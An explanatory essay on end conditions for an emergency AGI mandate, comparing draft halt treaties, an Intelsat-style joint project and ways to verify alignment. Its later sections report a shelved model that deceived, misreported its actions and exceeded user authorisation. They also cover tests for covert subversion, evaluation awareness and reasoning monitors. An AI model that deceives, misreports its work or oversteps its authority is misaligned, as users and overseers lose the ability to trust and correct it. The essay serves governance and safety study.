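# When Is the Acute AI Risk Period Over? End Conditions for an Emergency AGI Mandate

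## What is the acute AI risk period, and what would be handed over?

The acute AI risk period is the time during which someone could cause an irreversible catastrophe soon after learning to build sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence. The term is used in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Some participants doubt that competing companies and states can get through this period unharmed, and propose an emergency mandate that would temporarily give one national or international body exceptional authority over AI development. This could be a monopoly on building the strongest systems, for example, or the power to enforce a ban. Once the worst danger has passed, the body would hand over its authority to ordinary or permanent institutions.

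Someone would have to recognise the right moment for the handover, and the people who speak of an acute risk period disagree about what would end it.

### Two meanings, two endings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out the narrower meaning in the strategic notes to a fundraising appeal. Working backwards from a good long-run future, MIRI (2017) argued that nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and that a group that hurried to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a "stable period" to gather knowledge and improve its judgment. The acute risk period has to end before the stable period can begin, because people would make irreversible choices under severe time pressure while AGI threatened an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally permanent ruin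 of humanity's prospects) within a few decades.

MIRI expected that ending the period would require some new risk-mitigating technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other tool that could produce one in time. In its scenario, a careful project would build an AGI that reliably does what its operators intend, give it a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, and use the results to end the period. MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI", a phrase some readers misunderstood. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not to the effort spent on safety. It adds that the scenario was what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

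MIRI's circle calls the decisive use of such a system a "pivotal act". The usual example is a swarm of tiny machines that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips that much AI runs on. People cite it to show how much power is involved, not to recommend it. On this account, the acute risk period ends when nobody can destroy the world with AGI any longer. Knowing how to align an AGI would not be enough, because someone would still have to build the aligned system and use it to stop the others.

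The term "acute risk period" also has a broader meaning: the whole period of history in which anyone could destroy civilisation by any means, including nuclear war. In this sense, the period ends only when humanity has matured as a civilisation and spread so far among the stars that no single act could kill everyone.

The acute period could end centuries earlier in one sense than in the other. Suppose an international body has shut down every dangerous AI project and can detect new ones, but several states still have nuclear arsenals and a competent laboratory can still engineer a plague. In MIRI's sense, the acute period is over for as long as the shutdown holds. In the wider sense, it continues much as before. A mandate that used the wider sense would let a body created to control AI stay in office because of nuclear and biological threats. The narrow sense suits a mandate over AI better,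 but the drafters would still have the awkward task of deciding whether a pathogen designed with AI's help counts as an AI danger or a biological one.

MIRI's early account also suggests that the period would end with a datable event. *Pivotal acts means something specific* records a disagreement about that. One side held that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads away from this outcome without major deliberate action. The other side compared the problem to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe mostly through layered defences and many modest interventions. On that view, the pressures that push developers toward safety could become strong enough without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. If so, an official charged with declaring the period over would have no event to cite and would have to pick a point in a gradual change.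 A narrower remark in the same discussion, that delay alone does not end the period, bears directly on mandates. Six years' grace is enough only if some other plan can finish the job in that time, and otherwise the delay must last as long as the work takes.

MIRI has since moved away from the single technical act. By its next major change of strategy, MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed soon enough, and it put its main effort into policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed", and until it could keep such systems out of malicious or incautious hands. In a footnote, MIRI concedes that regulators may struggle to determine when it has become safe to proceed. It mentions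 enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains in software as alternatives to building AGI from scratch, partly because the criteria for success would be much clearer. Proposals for an emergency mandate over AGI, from the treaty MIRI later drafted to plans for a single project modeled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, must directly address the problem of determining when it is safe to proceed.

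### How much danger may remain?

Neither meaning fixes how much danger may be left when the period ends. Let *r* be the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year, provided that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the year is 1 − *r*. If the hazard stays the same from year to year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is the remainder:

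1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At a hazard of 1% a year, the cumulative risk over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. At 0.01% a year, it is about 0.1%. Over a century, the same two hazards give roughly 63% and 1%. Any hazard above zero leaves some risk, so "over" can only mean that the risk has fallen below a chosen level for a stated length of time. A society that will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century therefore needs to keep the hazard at or below about 0.01% a year.

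The same calculation applies to projects instead of years. If ten developers reach dangerous capability and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk is again about 9.6%. One developer's safe success does not end the period for everyone else. For a mandate, the relevant hazard is the one that would exist after the handover, because the hazard may be far lower while the emergency body is still inspecting, guarding and forbidding.

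The philosopher Toby Ord considers how low the risk must be over a much longer period. In *The Precipice*, he uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low", as quoted in *What is existential security*. Ord thinks zero risk is impossible and proposes a risk budget for humanity's entire future. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%. The commentary on Ord adds that a constant risk can also suffice if it is tiny, since one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

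Ord distinguishes escaping immediate danger from building lasting safeguards. An emergency mandate is for the first task. If it had to continue until humanity reached existential security, it would last for generations.

Whether the risk will fall at all is disputed. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to set limits or perishes. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), models this as a risk that stays high for *N* centuries, then drops to a much lower level and remains there. Thorstad uses the model to test whether reducing existential risk has the astronomical value that some people claim for it, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how long the perils last and how low the risk then falls. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during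 the perils, and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the action is worth 160 times the value of one century of human existence. If the perils last twenty centuries and the later risk is the same, it is worth three times that value. If they last two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, it is worth 1.6 times that value.

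Thorstad doubts that the risk will drop so far and stay down. New technology made the present dangerous, and future technology is likely to be more powerful still. He considers three reasons for hope and finds each too weak:

- Humanity may grow wiser. Thorstad finds the mechanism vague. Even complete international unity would raise the importance of survival to a decision-maker by a factor of twenty at most, if that decision-maker already answers for 5% of the world's people.
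- Richer societies may buy more safety, as they have sometimes cleaned up their rivers and air. The economic model behind this hope, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology. It also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally.
- People may settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in ten thousand, against one in six for existential risk as a whole.

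In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that AI might end the time of perils by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, discusses this argument. It argues that a constant yearly risk suits nuclear war, where each further year of exposure adds danger, but that the arrival of ASI is more like a single event that humanity either survives or does not. A formula that counts the risk from ASI again every year therefore overstates the long-run danger. The reply grants that some risk might persist afterwards unless a benign ASI gained a permanent advantage over all competitors. The reference entry *Time of perils* lists similar reasons for optimism, including aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI, and AI police systems that enforce weapons treaties for billions of years.

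Where these arguments rely on AI, the risk stays low because some controlling power stays in place. If safety is achieved this way, the emergency body's authority could be transferred but could not simply lapse, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the mandate to end.

Thorstad's doubt weakens the idea of a handover less than it weakens the astronomical claims he was attacking. A yearly hazard of 0.01% amounts to about 1% per century, which is too high to support those claims but might still be low enough to end an emergency. However, if the mandate ends only when the hazard falls below a level the founders chose, and the hazard never does, the mandate will be permanent.

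### Which powers would change hands?

An emergency mandate would bundle together at least four powers, and they need not all end on the same day.

The development monopoly is the exclusive right to build AI systems above some level of capability. Under a ban on building them, it is only the right to refuse permission. Ending the monopoly means letting others build these systems.

Control of the strongest systems is a separate matter, covering who may run them, set their tasks, alter them and copy them. A legislature can repeal a monopoly, but the systems will still exist afterwards, and somebody must take them over, lock them away or delete them. In 2017 MIRI wanted any project that built AGI to have "trustworthy command". *Two clarifications* explains that this meant a leadership fully aware of the danger, in which non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders needed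 to delete a code base or abort the project. MIRI also wanted the project to show moral humility and not rush to carry out every idea that sounded good. These rules cover conduct during the emergency but don't specify who should take over command afterwards.

Enforcement against others includes inspecting data centres, tracking chips, punishing violators and perhaps, as a last resort, using force. It may well have to continue after the monopoly ends, because someone will still have to stop reckless developers once many people are allowed to build advanced AI.

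The last item on the list is secrecy. MIRI asked for strong operational security and "research closure", which means keeping research results inside the project. Lifting secrecy is harder to reverse than relaxing inspections, because an authority can tighten inspections again, with some difficulty, but cannot unpublish a method. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from seeing the evidence they would need to judge whether the danger has passed.

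The order in which a body gives up these powers therefore matters. If it publishes its methods before anyone can police their use, it loses much of its monopoly in practice, even if it keeps the monopoly by law. If it gives up enforcement while the monopoly is still law, only conscientious developers will hold back.

### The trigger and its two errors

Nobody can measure the hazard directly, so a mandate needs a trigger, which is the whole arrangement that turns a fact about the world into a change of authority. A trigger has five parts. The end condition is the state of affairs that must hold before the mandate ends, and the indicator is the observable evidence for it. The certifier is the person or body whose finding counts as proof. The decision rule sets what follows from that finding, such as an automatic transfer or a vote by a stated majority. The default is what happens to the mandate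 if nobody decides anything.

Suppose a treaty's condition for ending a monopoly is that no outside group could build a dangerous system in less than a year. The indicator might be the number of advanced chips that inspectors cannot account for, and an independent inspectorate might certify that the condition has been met. Two thirds of the member states might have to approve the handover, and the monopoly might continue if they never manage to vote. If the monopoly instead lapsed unless the members renewed it, the same deadlock would end it.

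A trigger can fire too early or too late. A premature handover ends the mandate while the hazard without the emergency body is still higher than the level its founders chose. This could lead to the catastrophe that the mandate existed to prevent, with no chance to correct the mistake. An overdue handover leaves extraordinary power in a few hands after the danger has passed, and it may hold back benefits that people could by then enjoy safely. MIRI, despite its pessimism, writes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed ASI.

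Vague wording protects against neither error. A mandate that runs "until AI is safe" has a condition for ending but no indicator, certifier or default. An impatient government could declare the condition met after one quiet year, or an entrenched agency could keep denying it for decades, and nobody could cite the mandate's wording to contradict them.

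## What end conditions do existing proposals contain?

The most detailed plans for an emergency mandate include draft treaties, which can be checked for the five parts of a trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to progress toward ASI. A related draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would place the halt under a new world agency. The research organisation Forethought instead prefers a joint project that builds AGI. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a short treaty modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Intelsat's founding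 text, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), is a useful comparison because Intelsat's members eventually replaced it.

Neither halt treaty has an end condition in its articles on governance, purpose, revision or duration. Forethought's draft sets a deadline for making a new agreement, whether or not the danger has passed by then.

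| Proposal | End condition | Certifier | Decision rule | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: halt led by the United States and China | None in the articles above; four suggestions in the commentary | None | Consensus of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The halt continues |
| If Anyone Builds It: halt under a world agency | None in the articles above | None | Every party must accept an amendment | The halt continues |
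| Forethought: joint AGI project | New terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | An expert committee may date AGI; nobody certifies safety | Two thirds of votes for amendments; no stated rule for the new terms | Not stated |
| UK Treaty Series: Intelsat, 1964 | Entry into force of new terms, with 1 January 1970 as the target | None | Negotiation at an international conference | The interim terms continue |

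### The two treaties for a halt

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation), and inspectors must approve and monitor any training run above 10²². Chip monitoring and limits on research support these ceilings. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their commentary suggests four conditions for lifting it:

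- an alignment research field with a record, several years long, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

Scher and colleagues offer these conditions as suggestions, leave the details open to debate, and add that world leaders might also want to see progress on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. They do not specify whether all the conditions must hold or only some, a choice that would greatly affect how long the halt lasts. If four conditions each had an independent 80% chance of holding by a given year, the chance that all four held would be 41%. With eight conditions, it would be 17%.

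Someone would also have to judge whether the first two conditions had been met. A few years of success with today's systems might satisfy one government and strike another as irrelevant to ASI. "Consensus" could mean agreement among nine tenths of alignment researchers or among the official advisers of two governments. The fourth condition is partly circular. A global project's good conduct should help to lift the ban on ASI, but Article I forbids every party to develop ASI by any means, so the project could not work toward ASI until the members had amended that ban.

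Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last for decades. They doubt five years would be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. *A Narrow Path*, another plan for a halt, gives a figure of 20 years. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch six hypothetical stages, from the first exchanges of information between the United States and China to the arrival of superintelligence. In the fifth, the world works on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, and in the sixth it applies the solutions. The sketch includes no test for moving from the fifth stage to the sixth.

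The binding text is stricter than the commentary. Article I bans ASI with no time limit. The preamble's phrase "under present conditions" implies that conditions could change, but the preamble doesn't define what change would count or create a procedure for recognising one. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Article XIV, on revision, lists no conditions for lifting the halt, and MIRI's *Summary* of all fifteen articles mentions none.

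The definition of ASI in Article II makes this stricter still. It covers any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would do so. A perfectly aligned superintelligence would therefore remain illegal until the members amended the agreement, even if alignment were completely solved.

That power belongs to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council needs consensus for any proactive decision, so each member has a reverse veto, the power to keep a measure in force by refusing to agree to end it. If in fifteen years American officials accepted that alignment works and Chinese officials did not, the halt would continue. The Chinese officials might be right, but they might also want the halt to continue because it benefits China, since Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up the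 American lead in AI. Article XIV would not require them to offer evidence or even a reason.

Other states would have less say. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The conference would assess whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, not whether it was still needed. The Council could admit new members, but each would gain a reverse veto, making the halt harder to end.

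Scher and colleagues chose this bias deliberately because they want the agreement to withstand short-term pressure to weaken it. A premature handover could also be fatal, whereas a late one would usually do less harm. The choice is reasonable if a member that refuses to end the halt must identify a condition that hasn't been met. Without an agreed condition, however, outsiders can't tell a well-founded refusal from a self-serving one.

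The members could also relax the halt without formally ending it. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, could change the FLOP ceilings unless a Council member vetoed the change. In urgent cases its director could act alone for thirty days. A series of small increases could loosen the halt considerably without anyone determining that the danger had passed.

The halt could also weaken while the rules stayed the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If this continued for five years, a training run at the legal ceiling would match one that uses 243 times (3⁵) as much computation today. The limits on research are meant to prevent this. If researchers evaded them, the default in the table, "the halt continues", would still hold legally, but the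 halt would provide less protection.

A member that believed the danger was over could try to withdraw under Article XV, but it would remain under much the same ban after leaving. It would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms-control treaties, and give twelve months' notice. During those months it would have to help inspectors make sure that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would surrender or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. After it left, other states could still act against it if they found credible evidence that it was working toward ASI.

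Scher and colleagues note that treaties of unlimited duration do end in practice. Sometimes a new treaty replaces the old one, as the agreement that created the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and sometimes a party withdraws. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. Scher and colleagues can imagine their own agreement ending in a similar way. World leaders might come to fear that a covert project would build ASI despite the halt. They might then weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves, so the halt could end when the danger was greatest.

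The draft from If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same terms on duration, withdrawal and reviews, but it distributes power differently. A 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, could change technical definitions by majority vote. Amending the treaty itself would be much harder, because a third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment and all of them would then have to accept it. If the council recommended the change, parties that did not respond would count as accepting it, but a single rejection within 90 days would still defeat it.

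The commentary on the draft cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for this rigidity. That treaty requires a majority of its parties to approve an amendment, a far lower bar than the draft's, but they have never amended it. If a halt treaty had the same 191 parties, each could block an end to the halt, so a small state could prolong it to bargain for something unrelated to AI.

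According to a closing note, the draft doesn't cover the end of the halt because governments can agree to stop the race without a shared vision of how AI development might eventually continue. A broader treaty could include such a vision, but agreeing on one looks like an additional, difficult step. Leaving it out is sensible for getting a treaty signed, but it postpones the hardest negotiation until each government knows more about what it would gain or lose from the result. Today neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure who would benefit if the halt ended early, fifteen years from now. After fourteen years of inspecting each other's data centres, both might have a good idea, and the one that expected to lose would have little reason to agree on a fair test for ending the halt.

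### A project under one government

Any signatory to a treaty can ask for an end clause before signing, but a national project may never offer that opportunity. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might take direct control of AGI development, without recommending that it do so. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The scope of this power is disputed. If the government could use it to monopolise the necessary computing power, it might effectively ban outside projects without passing a new law, and so without an occasion for anyone to write an end clause.

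Hastings-Woodhouse makes planning for the project's "end-state" a high-level priority, to begin as soon as the project does, if not long before. She recommends that the leadership work out how to handle sabotage and military threats as AGI approaches. It should also plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away its rivals' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. If no such plan looks possible, it should put diplomacy first. The recommendation covers what the United States would do with its lead, but includes no point at which the government would give up control.

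Some of the project's internal safeguards come closer to a trigger. Each new stage of development would require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. Congress could in principle ask the same board to certify that the monopoly was no longer needed. The board would be well placed to assess the project's own systems, but that certification would depend largely on what everyone else could build. Hastings-Woodhouse assigns the tracking of foreign rivals to a separate geopolitics division.

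### A joint project with a deadline

Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members could train systems above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval, and under oversight to ensure the systems could not meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so it can slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

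The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The 2045 deadline would apply even if AGI had not been developed.

An expert committee would, "if necessary", decide when AGI had arrived. Forethought's standard requires a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Honest experts could disagree by years about when that happened. The draft doesn't specify who would appoint the committee or how it would vote, and any country that did well under the interim terms would have a reason to hope for a late date. The 2045 backstop limits how much it could gain by arguing for one.

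The deadline would at least force the members to reopen the question, which neither halt treaty does. But it isn't tied to the level of danger. The project would go on from AGI to superintelligence, so the five years might end when the risk was greatest. The members could also use the definitive arrangements to make the monopoly permanent. Forethought describes its proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. One of its general aims is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A promise to renegotiate serves that aim well enough, but it doesn't help anyone recognise when the acute risk period is over.

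### Could the United States block the handover?

Votes in the project would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52%. A major decision, such as amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any such decision on its own, as could any other member with more than a third of the votes. To pass one, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points from its partners.

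This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote. The other founders would together hold 15% of the equity, the project would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing, and later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. But companies would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, voting shares would make up 77% of the equity, and the United States would have 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, of the vote, enough to pass major decisions by itself. The same would be true at the start, before any of the 23% was sold. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carried no votes, the United States would have nearly 78% of the vote.

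Forethought's summary of the proposal gives the United States "52% of votes", which would avoid the problem if the treaty fixed that figure, but the treaty text only ties votes to equity. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so any four founders could block the United States. The treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. Under the appendix alone, if companies held the later shares, the United States could amend the treaty without the support of any ally, including by deleting the deadline for definitive arrangements.

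It is also unclear whether the two-thirds rule would apply to those arrangements. The draft's list of major decisions includes amendments but not these arrangements. If members treated them as an ordinary decision, the American majority would be enough to approve them. If members negotiated a new treaty instead, each country would decide for itself whether to sign.

The draft has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. The interim treaty might continue, since none of its provisions end it. The United States would then keep its majority and lose little by delaying. Or a member might argue that it had accepted the restrictions only until the deadline. The ban on large training runs outside the project could then collapse, perhaps only five years after AGI, and the countries best prepared to race would benefit most. One sentence would remove the doubt, and Intelsat's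 founders included one in their agreement.

### How Intelsat's interim terms ended

Article XV of the 1964 Intelsat agreement kept the interim terms in force until the definitive ones took effect. Article IX required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options within a year of the first global system starting operation, and no later than 1 January 1969. The report had to represent all shades of opinion and cover several questions, including whether to make the interim arrangements permanent. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months. The target for bringing the definitive terms into force was 1 January 1970.

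The founders also set minimum terms for the definitive arrangements in advance. The arrangements had to remain open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the members' investments and let every party contribute to general policy. Forethought's draft borrows the idea of an interim period but doesn't require a report or a conference, and it sets no minimum terms for the result.

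The United States accepted these commitments to get a quick and favourable deal, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with roughly 60% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share above half. An American company, Comsat, managed the satellites. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock, so the Europeans couldn't block a launch or a budget forever. No similar rule applied to deadlock over the definitive terms.

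The committee delivered its report on time, in December 1968. The conference that opened in February 1969 produced little more than an agenda, rules for making decisions and a committee to reduce the number of rival proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a compromise, which a working group spent the rest of the year turning into a draft. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971 and opened it for signature that August. A footnote to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973. The interim period, planned for a little over five years, had lasted nearly eight and a half.

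The default made this delay harmless. The satellites kept working, and in 1969, during the negotiations, the network achieved global coverage in time to broadcast the moon landing. A similar delay in an AGI project would give one country three more years of majority control over what might be the most powerful technology in the world. That might still be better than letting the restrictions lapse, but the founders would need to choose it knowingly.

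The United States could have prolonged the interim period much further by refusing to accept the new agreement, but it chose not to. The agreement could enter into force only once two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the investment quotas, had accepted it. The American quota was above half, so the others could not reach two thirds without it. The new terms capped the American vote at 40% and made it easier to set up rival regional systems. Management passed from Comsat to Intelsat itself after a transition that lasted until 1979, so control of the satellites changed hands later than the votes did.

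Forethought reports that the United States gave way partly because it had expected to lose its dominance when it signed the interim terms. It had set up Intelsat largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and keeping control would have undermined that victory. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. Those countries had some leverage because the 1964 agreement let any party leave on three months' notice.

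The partners in an AGI project may not keep as much leverage once AGI exists. Before then, the Netherlands and Japan can threaten to withhold equipment that the United States needs for its chips. Afterwards, the country with the systems on its territory might need its partners much less. Forethought worries that the United States might seize full control of the data centres at that point. It proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. It would also divide the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) among the founders, so that unlocking them required the consent of two thirds. If engineers can make the encryption work, the partners would still have some bargaining power when they negotiated the definitive terms.

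Intelsat's definitive terms also ended eventually. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin, 2005) recounts how private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables eroded its position from the 1980s. By 2000, Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit. That year, the US Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat's privatisation, which began in 2001, and in 2005 private investors bought the fleet for $5 billion. The member states kept a small body with no satellites of its own to make sure the new owners continued to serve poor and remote countries.

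Competition was a clear sign to governments that they no longer needed a public satellite organisation. An AGI project could not rely on the same sign, because any capable rivals that appeared during the acute risk period would be the danger its monopoly existed to prevent.

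## Could verified alignment mark the end?

Verified alignment seems a natural condition for ending an emergency mandate, but a treaty would have to specify what must be verified. The mandate would exist largely because nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what its operators intend, and two of the four conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their halt concern that problem. However, "alignment is verified" could refer to one model, to a way of training models, or to the competence of a whole research field. If the treaty didn't specify which, a worldwide monopoly could end because a single model had passed its tests.

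### A system, a method or a field

A *system claim* is a claim that an existing model, used in a certain way, behaves as its operators intend. The evidence comes from tests of that model and from records of how its developers trained and guarded it. The claim doesn't extend to the next model, even one from the same company.

A *method claim* is the claim that a certain way of training produces well-behaved systems. To verify it, independent teams would have to apply the method to many models of different sizes and designs and get good results each time. They would also need a reason to expect it to keep working on models more capable than any they had tried. Without one, they would have verified the method only within the range they tested.

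A *field claim* is that the world can trust alignment researchers with systems nobody has built yet. The researchers would have to foresee how a new kind of system might fail, notice when a familiar method stops working, and hold back when they were unsure. The best evidence would be a public record of predictions they made before each new generation of models and checked afterwards, including warnings that turned out to be right.

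Only the field claim is relevant to the whole acute risk period. After a handover, many developers would build systems that no certifier had examined, some using methods that don't exist today. The danger then would depend on whether people could judge each system before it did harm, and a good result for one model or one method wouldn't show that they could.

### What goes into a safety case

Developers increasingly use safety cases to support claims about their systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Engineers start from an overall claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each and explain why the evidence supports it. The work begins with the first designs and continues until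 the system is retired.

An assessment now under way at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an idea of what the smaller claims could be for AI. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them is Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months on four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

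- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests, and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims depend on one another. A clean history of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Even if Apollo confirmed all four, its findings would apply to the models it examined, not to any that OpenAI or anyone else trains next.

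Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In their view, AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but they base their argument for an engine's safety on decisions they made throughout its design, rather than on the lack of crashes in testing. One AI safety case template cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but didn't explain how the evidence supported the claim. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. That risk would be acute for a certifier whose government was impatient to end a mandate.

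Engineers understand why a turbine blade cracks, but AI developers have no comparable account of why a model acts as it does, so even careful design decisions can give less support to a claim that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

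### Behavioural tests

The most common evidence comes from putting a model into a situation and recording what it does, which is a good way to find faults. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. However, it was less inclined to slacken when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

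The episode is modest evidence for a field claim, because researchers caught a problem before release and the company gave up a launch. It is also evidence against a method claim, because OpenAI's training produced a model the company was willing to release and then a successor that was worse on some of the qualities alignment training is meant to secure.

A clean result on an alignment test is harder to interpret than a bad one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model into every environment it might meet, so researchers rely on proxies and hope the results carry over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which they did not. A model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring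 and then restored limited access. That approach is sensible when people can survive the mistakes, but a mistake with a misaligned ASI might leave nobody alive to improve the tests.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. If a model behaves well because it has guessed what the examiners want, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Tests can also understate how well a model behaves. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the assessment itself, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

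So the tests retain some value for ranking models. But an end condition has to establish that the danger has fallen below some level, and a test can't do that if we don't know whether it overstates or understates how safely models behave in real use. Even with perfect tests, how much a long run of clean results could prove is a separate statistical question.

### Interpretability and written reasoning

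Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help researchers avoid some of these difficulties. It might reveal a hidden aim in a model that had behaved perfectly in every test. Scher and colleagues grant that researchers can sometimes find internal features that correspond to certain inputs or outputs, and can activate them. They add that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. Finding a feature linked to deception is informative, but if researchers find none, their tools may have missed it.

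Written reasoning is easier to inspect. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and a person or another AI system can read that text for signs of mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's "monitorability" as how reliably monitors can detect such problems from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

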